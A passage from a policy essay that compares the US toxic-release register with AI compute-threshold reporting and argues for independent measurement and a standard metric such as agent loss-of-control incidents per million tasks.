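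Other explanations are plausible. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and the agency ran a voluntary programme to reduce 17 of the chemicals. Nobody had comparable figures from before the register, so researchers can't easily separate these effects. Some of the reported fall may not have been real. Lori Bennear estimated that factories dropping below the reporting thresholds could account for up to 40 per cent of the decline reported in Massachusetts. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared companies' figures with readings from air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always show up in the air.

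Both problems could easily recur with AI. A developer could keep a model just below 10^26 FLOP, or count its computation in a way that puts it below that figure, and the public register would then list fewer dangerous projects. The remedy for false reports is independent measurement, like the air monitors. For a training run, the closest equivalents are the electricity meter and the cloud company's invoices.

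The register also measured every factory in pounds, every year, so a bad figure stood out. System cards don't allow that comparison because developers choose their own tests and change them between models, and investors or customers can't punish the worst performer if they can't tell who it is. If every developer had to report how many times it lost control of an agent per million tasks, using one definition, the figure would be crude, just as a total in pounds doesn't show how poisonous each chemical is. But people could still see which company was doing worse than the others and whether it improved.
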